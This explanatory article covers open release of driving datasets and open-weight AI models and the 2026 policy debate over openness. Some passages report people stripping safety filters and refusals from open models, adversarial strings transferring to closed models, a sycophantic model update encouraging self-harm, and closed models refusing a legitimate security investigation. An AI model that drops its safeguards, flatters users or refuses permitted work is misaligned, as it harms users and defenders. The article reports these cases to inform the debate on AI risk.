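# Open release of driving datasets and pretrained image models, and the debate among AI developers over openness

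## What is released, and the degrees of openness

In machine learning, open release means publishing the materials behind a system, such as the data, the labels people attached to it, the code and the trained model, so that anyone can download and reuse them. Universities and companies have released driving datasets and image models this way since about 2012, and much research on computer vision and self-driving cars builds on something another group published. Some developers of large language models publish their models, while others only sell access, and by the summer of 2026 American companies were petitioning policymakers over this difference.

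### Datasets, benchmarks and pretrained models

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples with the right answers attached. For driving, the examples are recordings from a car's sensors: photographs, distance measurements from a laser scanner (lidar), sometimes radar, and a log of the car's movement. Annotators then add the labels, such as a box around each pedestrian and a tag with the word "pedestrian". *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) counted 265 driving datasets, some of them generated in simulators, and found lidar data in 93. Labelling is slow and expensive, so a group may well publish the recordings but withhold the labels, or label only a small part.

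A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed task and score, which lets groups compare their methods. The organisers usually publish the labels for part of the data and keep the test labels on their own server. A researcher runs a model on the test images, uploads its predictions and gets back a score. If the test labels were public, people would tune their models to them, on purpose or not, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of performance. So even a benchmark regarded as open often has a part that is deliberately kept closed.

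A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. After training, the weights and a short program to run them are enough to use the model. A pretrained model is one that a developer has trained on a large general dataset and others reuse for different tasks. For years, that dataset in computer vision was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A team that wanted to read road signs would take a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on the team's own, much smaller set of pictures. This works because a network that can sort photographs already responds to edges, textures and shapes, which appear in nearly every image task.

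The saving is even larger with language models. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a group that downloads the weights avoids that cost.

### What a person can do with the weights

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service, by sending requests to the developer's computers and receiving answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public.

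Privacy is the most immediate difference. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to give twenty million de-identified conversations to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. A hospital or law firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps the records itself. The hardware required varies widely. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that 16 gigabytes of memory is enough for the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, and a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor for the larger. Few users can run the largest open-weight models, even though anyone may download them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026 with weights to follow, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at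 half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of some eighteen 80-gigabyte processors.

Weights also let researchers inspect a model by recording its intermediate calculations and changing them to see the effect, though having these numbers is not enough to understand them. A customer of a closed service usually sees only the model's answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making independent safety research possible on something close to a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time).

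Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model for uses such as a minority language or medical note-taking without asking permission. Some closed services sell fine-tuning too, but the developer runs the job and can refuse it. Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests and filter its inputs and outputs, but someone with the weights can train away the refusals and leave out the filters. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards deliberately disabled.

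Finally, the holder can pass the model on, modified or not. Some of a closed model's abilities can also be passed on through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, but open weights make this easier to do at scale and in private. NVIDIA, the chip maker, offers the largest of its Alpamayo driving models partly for distillation. Developers run it in a data centre and use its outputs to train models small enough to run in a car.

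### The parts of a release

A developer can publish or withhold each part separately, so calling a release "open" does not specify which parts it includes. A fully open model is one released with its weights, training data, code and evaluation. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual releases vary.

| Part | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training data | Withheld | Usually withheld | Published |
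| Labels and fine-tuning examples | Withheld | Usually withheld | Published |
| Tests | Scores, if anything | Scores, sometimes test code | Test data and scoring code |
| Code | Withheld | Code to run the model | Code to run and to train it |
| Weights | Withheld | Published | Published, often with snapshots from during training |
| Training recipe | Withheld or outlined | Described in part | Complete enough to repeat the run |
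| Licence | Terms of service | Anything from permissive to restrictive | Usually permissive |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access. Four would normally be called closed: models that outsiders cannot use at all, can use only through an app, can call from their own software, or can also fine-tune through the developer's service. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) divides a release into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. The lowest class requires the final weights and basic documentation, the middle class adds the code and test data, and the highest adds the training data and the snapshots. A release does not qualify for a class if any component required for that class has restrictive licence terms.

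The term "open source" causes the most trouble. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, also has one for AI, which requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most models that the press calls open source don't meet this definition, usually because the training code and the account of the data are missing. The definition does not require the data itself where the developer cannot legally share it, but the top class of *The Model Openness Framework* does. A description of the data is probably not enough for anyone who wants to check what a model was trained on.

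*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents two fully open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, from a project led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The project publishes the weights, snapshots, code and recipes, and every training dataset is available for download. However, users must accept a use policy before they download the final models. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models trail open-weight models in capability and are becoming rarer as costs rise.

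Some releases reverse the usual pattern by including the training recipe but not the weights. For one set of experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the researchers published the recipes and results of 48 training runs but not the weights, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small language model trained for no more than $5,090, notes that a pipeline can be fully reproducible in principle and still cost too much for a small research group to rerun. Such a group may find the weights more useful than the recipe.

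### Why the licence matters

Anyone who downloads a dataset or model still needs permission to use it, which the publisher grants or limits through a licence. Several well-known driving datasets, including KITTI, have terms that forbid commercial use, so a university can train models on them freely but a carmaker cannot put the resulting models in a product. NVIDIA introduced its first Alpamayo models for research and development. In August 2026 it put the whole family under the OpenMDW-1.1 licence, which allows carmakers and others to use the models commercially, modify them and redistribute them.

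Developers tend to release model weights under software licences such as Apache 2.0, which lets people use and modify code with few conditions. *The Model Openness Framework* objects that weights are data, which most software licences do not directly address, and recommends open-data licences instead. The worry is that a publisher might start to demand royalties once a model is widely used, which the framework describes as an untested legal grey area. Other developers write their own restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 limits how people may use the model, so the framework does not count it as open source.

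A licence restriction only binds people who expect consequences for breaking it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese military users had worked with Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Licence terms therefore have a large effect on which businesses can build on a release, but do little to stop someone who is already willing to break the law.

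### Why nobody can take the weights back

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI released for download that August. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot correct those copies.

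Hosting sites can delete a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier for casual misusers. Deletion does not remove copies on private disks, which their owners can share again. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open release, acknowledges that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Developers also lose control of datasets once they release them.

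Because a release cannot be undone, much of the argument concerns what a developer should do beforehand. One option is staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, with time between them to look for harm. Another is to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. A model that explains only what any library book explains adds little marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that many small increases in risk can still add up to a large one, which matters if every developer compares its model only with the last one another developer released.

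### Timeline

- 2012: Researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago publish KITTI, a driving benchmark recorded from a car.
- 2012: A University of Toronto team wins the ImageNet competition with a neural network, and researchers soon begin to reuse ImageNet-trained networks for other tasks.
- 2019: Self-driving companies, including Waymo, Argo AI, Lyft and the makers of nuScenes, publish large driving datasets.
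- 2019: OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November, citing possible misuse.
- August 2022: Stability AI and its partners publish the weights of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- July 2026: Companies including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta publish the open-weights letter; Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories by August 2.
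- August 2026: NVIDIA releases the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 34 billion of them.

### The two questions

The early entries concern systems that label pictures or record streets. The later ones concern general models not far from the frontier. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay that takes neither side, puts the best closed models only about six months ahead of the best open-weight one. It explains that open weights appeal to people because a user's own copy is the only kind of AI that no company can restrict or withdraw. It also describes the worry that nobody can refuse service to a criminal who has a copy.

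Open release raises the questions of whether it speeds safe and broad development and whether it concentrates risk or spreads it. The first depends on diffusion, the spread of a technique or capability to people and organisations that did not create it, and on whether they gain the ability to build reliable systems or only to run somebody else's. On the second, publishing weights gives many people access to a dangerous capability, while keeping models closed leaves it with a few companies, whose failures and decisions then affect everyone who depends on them. The answers also depend on whether developers can keep an openness norm, a shared expectation about what to publish, when, and after which checks, because a developer that holds back achieves little if a rival releases something equivalent a few months later.

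## The case for releasing datasets and models openly

Supporters of open release argue that data and models do more good when many people can work on them. Self-driving companies said this about research data, where little was at risk, and software companies now say it about some of the most capable language models.

### Waymo's reasons for sharing driving data

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published its Open Dataset in August 2019. By then, its cars had driven more than 10 million miles autonomously in 25 cities. Waymo gave researchers free access to 1,000 driving segments of 20 seconds each, recorded with five lidars and five cameras. The release included 12 million 3D labels and 1.2 million 2D labels for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

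Waymo's main reason for releasing its dataset was that access to data can turn an idea into an innovation. A research group with a new way to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road needs continuous footage to test it, and few groups can afford a fleet of cars with lidars. Waymo hoped for progress on perception, behaviour prediction and domain adaptation (getting a system trained in one setting to work in another). It expected the results to help robotics and computer vision as well as driving.

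Waymo gave up little by releasing the segments, which total about five and a half hours of driving. It kept the rest of its recordings and its driving system. A company can be generous by the standards of academic research and still hold back most of what a competitor would need. Publishing the weights of a leading language model gives away more, because the weights are nearly the finished product.

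### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, links the timing to Moonshot's Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones. On July 24 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, opposed a ban in his first post on X and shared the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

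The letter had 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft, Meta, the investor Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and datasets. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading sellers of closed models, had not signed. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

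### Access, competition and control

The signatories argue that with open weights, a startup, university or public agency does not have to train its own model. It can run a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs one. The signatories think AI will be affordable across billions of everyday tasks only if organisations choose models this way.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites supporting figures from a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The report found that running open models cost between a sixth and a fiftieth of what it had three years earlier. By some measures, open models were within 3% of closed ones on certain tasks, including coding. However, Mozilla signed the letter, and the gap may be larger on harder work. The cost argument still looks sound for routine work.

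The signatories expect open weights to create competition among model developers, cloud companies, chip makers and application developers. The developer of a closed model sets its price, but any cloud company can host an open model if the licence allows it, so hosts have to compete for customers. Replit, which signed the letter, sells coding tools built on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices.

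Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds an argument about harnesses, the software around a model that fits it to a particular job. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that turns Anthropic's Claude models into a programming tool. Brookings expects the developer of a closed model to build only a few harnesses, while anyone can build and sell one for an open model. This probably overstates the difference, since outsiders can also build harnesses for a closed model through its developer's service, though on terms the developer can change.

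The signatories' third concern is this kind of dependence. They want customers to be able to keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and run it anywhere, without being locked into one provider. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre and has to keep working when the connection fails.

Customers can also lose access to a closed model for reasons they have no say in. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns. A business with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. A government that believed the model was dangerous would see that continued use as a reason not to publish the weights.

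### Scrutiny, defence and single points of failure

The signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer, the claim their opponents dispute most. When weights are public, a broad community can study a model's behaviour, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Outsiders may never detect the failures of a closed model. The signatories draw on the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and correct. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that the open-source operating system Linux runs more than 96% of the world's top million servers and all of its 500 fastest supercomputers.

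The comparison with open-source software supports part of the argument, because outsiders can inspect open weights as they can read open code. But open-source software became secure partly because its users install fixes. The owner of a web server updates the software when someone finds a security hole, because he wants the hole closed. If a model is found to help with a crime, its developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal who has the old one has no reason to switch.

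Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* distinguishes product safety, meaning whether developers and users have the tools to make an application safe, from preventing misuse by malicious people. The economists think openness generally improves product safety, because companies compete on safety and outsiders can audit the results. They acknowledge "vigorous debate" over whether wider access creates new risks of misuse. The signatories of the 2026 letter largely treat the two kinds of safety as one issue.

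On misuse, they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Brookings recounts, for instance, that Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion in July 2026 after closed models had refused much of the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

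The last safety argument is about concentration. If hospitals, banks and government agencies all depend on a handful of closed models, a breach or hidden fault in one of them affects everyone who uses it. The signatories call these models "single points of failure". This argument holds even if every closed developer is careful and honest, so it is harder to answer than a complaint about one company's conduct. It is weaker when everyone downloads the same open model, because a fault in the weights is then present in every copy. Open release therefore reduces this risk only if it leads to more good models being in use.

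### American leadership

The letter's title refers to a national argument that had become prominent by 2026. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), contrasts Washington, where officials increasingly treat AI as a security asset to control, with Beijing, which uses open models to spread Chinese technology across world markets. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, predict that startups and researchers worldwide will build on open tools because they are cheap to obtain and easy to modify. They believe the underlying models will become the infrastructure of the world's AI systems, so it matters which country supplies them.

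Brookings argues that the proposed American ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading abroad, because people elsewhere will adopt the best models they can get. It compares the ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese makers came to dominate other markets.

This kind of leadership does not keep technology from rivals, since a company in Shanghai can download an American open-weight model as easily as one in Chicago. The national argument will therefore not persuade people who worry mainly about what a rival state could do with a capable model, however many developers build on American weights.

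### What the signatories concede and what they ask for

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" once they leave the developer's control. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights and should tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but with open weights, thousands of people may already have the model when a serious harm is first demonstrated.

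They ask American policymakers to:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing power;
- pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
- avoid premature restrictions on open models;
- treat distillation as a legitimate technique, and deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

The request for shared datasets is close to what Waymo did in 2019. None of the requests obliges a signatory to publish anything, which helps explain how Google and OpenAI could sign while keeping most of their models closed. A long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that the industry opposes restrictions, but much weaker evidence that those companies will publish their best work.

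### Earlier statements

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, made much of the same argument for different reasons. It eventually gathered 1,821 signatures from individuals, including the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. They wanted openness to help independent researchers study the harms of AI, to help regulators monitor large systems, and to lower the barriers for new developers. They admitted that malicious people could abuse open models and that poorly equipped developers could deploy them badly, but held that the same was true of proprietary technology. They also said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open models.

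The 2023 statement is mainly concerned with safety and accountability and does not mention American leadership, the theme of the 2026 letter. The undated economists' statement concentrates on growth and competition. Nearly all of its thirty listed signatories are academics, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin. They compare open AI with encryption, which politicians once feared would help criminals communicate and which then made online commerce possible. The comparison shows that early fears about a technology can be exaggerated. It doesn't show that fears about open AI are exaggerated, because encryption conceals what a criminal does, while a capable model may do some of the criminal's work.

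In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", the best-known statement of the case for openness by a large developer. He called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and argued that it would give more people access to AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. The essay also described Meta as helping to make open-source AI the industry standard.

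### Meta's change of practice

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. In July 2025, a year after the 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. When Meta launched its next leading model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it did not release the weights. Fortune (2026) described the model as primarily an in-house tool. Meta's best model was therefore closed when the company became one of the original 25 signatories of the July letter.

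In August the company partly reversed course and released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechCentral.ie. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta distilled the model from Muse Spark and that it can run on a laptop. On October 12 Meta announced two more advanced models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, which Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, called the most capable American open-weight model so far, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. Wang also said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

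Zuckerberg explained the reasoning behind the August release in a Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, and is based on the idea that people with equal power keep one another in check. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

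The lawyer example works because a court case has two sides with similar tasks and a judge between them. Some threats are less symmetrical. Zuckerberg treats biological weapons separately, and proposes tighter control of physical materials, faster approval of treatments, and a change of strategy if harmful cases begin to emerge. The last proposal has the same weakness as the signatories' standard of demonstrated harm.

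Wonder's closed weights do not flatly contradict the essay, because a company that lets the public use a model through its apps is not keeping that model for itself, and Zuckerberg promised only to resume releasing "some" open models. But if wide access is enough, most of the essay's argument does not require open weights. Open weights are still desirable because a user's own copy limits the developer's power too, and Meta does not offer such copies of its strongest models. Zuckerberg, a prominent supporter of openness, also accepts that models should be checked before release. He announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.

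### Who profits from openness

Many of the companies that argue for open weights would also make money from them. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains customers when more models are freely available. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large NVIDIA customers, are trying to rely less on its chips, so the users of open models could become more important to it. Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, which both offer Muse Spark Open, can charge for hosting models they did not pay to train. Companies such as Replit, which build products on other people's models, want those models to be cheap. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, but Forlini suggests that it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

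Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away a model that its rivals need to sell. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the August essay never mentions advertising, although Meta took in $59.36 billion from it in a single quarter. Meta may also benefit from the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, a University of Florida paper, looks to longer-term payoffs to explain why firms open their models even when doing so earns them little in the short run.

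Forlini concludes that the companies' talk of democracy and leadership is hard to take at face value. Supporters can reply that an argument may be sound even if the people making it stand to gain, and that their opponents have interests too. The Next Web observes that the sellers of closed models would gain the most from a crackdown on open ones. The reply is correct, if limited, because NVIDIA's profits don't affect whether a hospital is better off with its own copy of a model. The economists, who have no chips to sell, also reached similar conclusions about competition.

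Companies' interests are a better guide to what they will do. Meta opened its strongest models while it was trying to set itself apart from OpenAI and Google, and became more selective once it was competing with them at the frontier. A policy that depends on companies continuing to publish excellent models for free makes sense only if there is some reason to expect that they will.

### What the case needs to be true

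The arguments for open release depend on several factual premises, and some could fail while others hold.

1. People who download data or weights learn to build and improve systems of their own. If most of them only run what somebody else made, open release still lowers costs but spreads much less capability.
2. Newcomers gain more than the companies that are already ahead. Large companies can use open releases as well, and they have more computing power and private data to combine with them.
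3. Outsiders find serious faults in open models, and the corrections reach the people who use them.
4. Defenders benefit at least as much as attackers, and soon enough to matter. An advantage that arrives years after an attack is of little use to the victims.
5. Harm from a release shows itself early and stays limited, so that a government which waits for evidence can still act on it.
6. Dependence on a few closed providers is more dangerous than the spread of capabilities that nobody can withdraw.
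7. Developers keep publishing models good enough for all this to matter, even when closed models would earn them more.

The first of these premises was enough to justify publishing Waymo's dataset, since a recording of a street in Phoenix is of little use to an attacker. The argument for publishing the weights of a frontier model depends on nearly all of them, and the premises about defenders and early warning matter most because a mistake about either could not be undone.

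## The case for keeping the most capable models closed

The main advocates of restraint agree that shared software, data and research have brought large benefits, and they would not restrict ordinary open-weight models. They worry about models capable enough to do great damage. They argue that developers who share everything have no leeway to slow down for safety, and that nobody can recall or supervise published weights.

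### Which kinds of openness Bostrom thought safe

When Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he knew of no academic work on the subject. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights as soon as practical. He judged each kind of openness separately, because a company can publish its safety methods while keeping its code secret.

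| What a developer shares | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good, because existing techniques spread faster | Risky once very advanced AI is close, because the race tightens |
| Data | Good, if users' privacy is safe | Much like code, though many datasets matter only for one application |
| Safety techniques | Good | Good, and the clearest case of all |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
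| Goals and governance | Good | Good, because rivals have less reason to distrust one another |

Bostrom judged the short-run effects of openness favourable because copying software costs almost nothing, so sharing it lets more people use what already exists. He made an exception for plainly harmful applications, such as the code for autonomous weapons. He was less sure about the medium term. A rule forcing every company to publish might reduce investment, since companies would profit less from their own ideas, but one developer choosing to publish more would probably speed up progress.

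His remark about data applies well to driving datasets. Recordings of streets help people build self-driving cars and probably contribute little to a race towards general AI.

### How openness could tighten a race

For the long run, Bostrom considered AI at or above human level and the two problems it raises. The control problem is how to make such a system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. His main objection to openness concerns control:

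1. Developers differ in their algorithms, code, computing power and data. If they all publish their algorithms and code, only computing power and data still separate them.
2. More developers can then build systems close to the best, and the leader's advantage shrinks.
3. Some safety work may be possible only when a system is nearly finished. If that work takes six months and the nearest rival is two months behind, a leader who stops to do it loses the lead.
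4. Safety may also cost performance. A developer far ahead can accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least until better methods arrive. A developer in a close race cannot.
5. The more developers there are near the front, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

This argument doesn't require any developer to be malicious, since even a careful one cuts corners if it expects a less careful one to win otherwise. Anthropic's Dario Amodei applied similar reasoning to countries in an interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the United States and China are neck and neck, both have every reason to keep pushing.

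The argument applies less directly to weights than to code and research, because weights do not show how to train the next model. Fully open models such as Apertus reveal much more, but they are too far behind the most capable models to affect the race much.

Zuckerberg hopes that people with equally powerful AI will keep one another in check. Bostrom's paper discusses an earlier version of this idea from Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who had said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom doubted this. Systems built from the same published code may share the same flaw, and a large number of AIs might compete with one another without any of them serving human interests. He also imagined an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and extremely costly to defend against. If many independent groups can make it, one eventually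 will, by accident or on purpose.

Bostrom did find long-run advantages in openness. Outsiders may improve safety more than performance, because developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities. Rivals who expect to share in the benefits also have less reason to rush. He still judged a tighter race among developers to be harmful from the standpoint of anyone whose priority is to avoid human extinction or permanent ruin. People who give more weight to those alive today have more reason to welcome such a race, since it could bring the benefits of AI sooner and spread them more widely.

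Anything a lab publishes years before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread anyway by the time it becomes dangerous, so a lab could publish openly at first and stop later. But Bostrom argued that a lab that keeps this option cannot credibly promise to share the final benefits, and Meta's retreat from openness as it began to compete at the frontier suggests he was right.

### Safety advocates disagreed from the start

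Bostrom (2016) had issued an earlier version as a technical report when the debate was already under way. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, described disagreement in the safety community about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities. Many people feared that a single company would build AGI and choose its values, while many others feared that anyone could misuse it if its code were public. Krakovna thought both groups had a point and that complete secrecy and complete openness would each be very bad.

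A simple model in Bostrom's paper shows why secrecy concentrates power even when nobody intends it. Suppose building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who share their ideas finds each one with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

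If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, a group of ten has about a 65% chance. When five ideas are missing, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. When everyone has published and only one idea is missing, the group is 6.5 times as likely to find it. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out the cost of computing power, which favours rich organisations whether or not they publish. Still, the model supports the fear that closed development favours whoever is already largest.

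As a compromise, Krakovna separated strategic information, such as goals and timelines, from technical information. She thought sharing strategic information was mostly beneficial. She considered technical papers and data safer to share than code, because reconstructing a working system from a paper is hard. She also suggested publishing the code that defines a system's objective but not the code that pursues it, so that the public could check what the system was for. By her reasoning, weights are among the most dangerous materials to share, because a person who downloads them doesn't have to reconstruct anything. She wanted leading companies to write joint guidelines on openness, though she admitted that outsiders would struggle to verify or enforce them.

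### Why published weights are hard to make safe

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expected that some foundation models (general pretrained models) would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous, and they thought better defences might later make release safe.

Advocates of keeping the most capable models closed argue in part that people can easily remove safeguards from open ones. A user could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting a single line of code. Fine-tuning can also restore dangerous abilities that the developer tried to remove, or add new ones. Cost is not a major obstacle either. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while hardware that could run it rented for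 about $4 an hour.

Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards of others. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same method worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. Supporters of openness can fairly answer that the researchers exposed a weakness in the closed models that developers could then work on fixing.

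A release is also irreversible, and honest users as well as criminals may keep an old version, because safety updates often remove abilities. Seger and colleagues give the example of an artist who makes nudes with an image generator and would lose that ability by updating. Companies also build products on open models, and a flaw in the original can persist in those products long after the developer has fixed it.

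Seger and colleagues judge whether publication favours attack or defence using questions from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. These ask whether attackers or defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether a good fix exists, and how easily it spreads. Attackers can often find flaws in ordinary software for themselves, and automatic updates fix them. AI is harder to fix because developers may not know why a model misbehaves, and their fixes are often partial. Seger and colleagues therefore expect openness to favour attackers more in AI than in software, but they call this conclusion tentative and expect the answer to vary from model to model.

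They also question how far open release spreads power. It lets more people build with AI and adapt it to their needs. It does less to spread the profits, because the original developer can take outsiders' improvements back into its own products. It does least for public control over AI, since a private company still decides on everyone's behalf whether to publish. They would prefer that developers give vetted researchers special access, release models in stages and let the public take part in major decisions.

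Seger and colleagues acknowledge that, under these alternatives, a company that chooses its own outside researchers may favour friendly ones and can limit which questions they study by limiting their access. They suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access instead.

### Amodei's position in July 2026

Seger and colleagues wrote about models that did not yet exist. By June 2026, Amodei was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were "clearly here". His main example was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

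On July 27, three days after the open letter appeared, he published a post on Anthropic's website explaining why the company had not signed. He wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because users pay only for the computing power to run them.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has. It could use that AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant to this danger whether the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one a company trains in secret for the Chinese army and security services.

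His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones for these risks, because developers can hardly enforce safeguards, monitor use or withdraw a model. But he thinks banning American businesses from running Chinese models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

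He proposes three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American developers.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls. He thinks it can bring them within months of the American frontier but not past it.
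- **Mandatory safety testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

The case for chip controls is plausible but incomplete. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* objects that Amodei relies on a six-year-old paper about the benefits of computing power, which is no longer the only source of progress. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models despite the existing controls. Amodei would attribute much of that to smuggling and distillation. If he is right, the controls need better enforcement.

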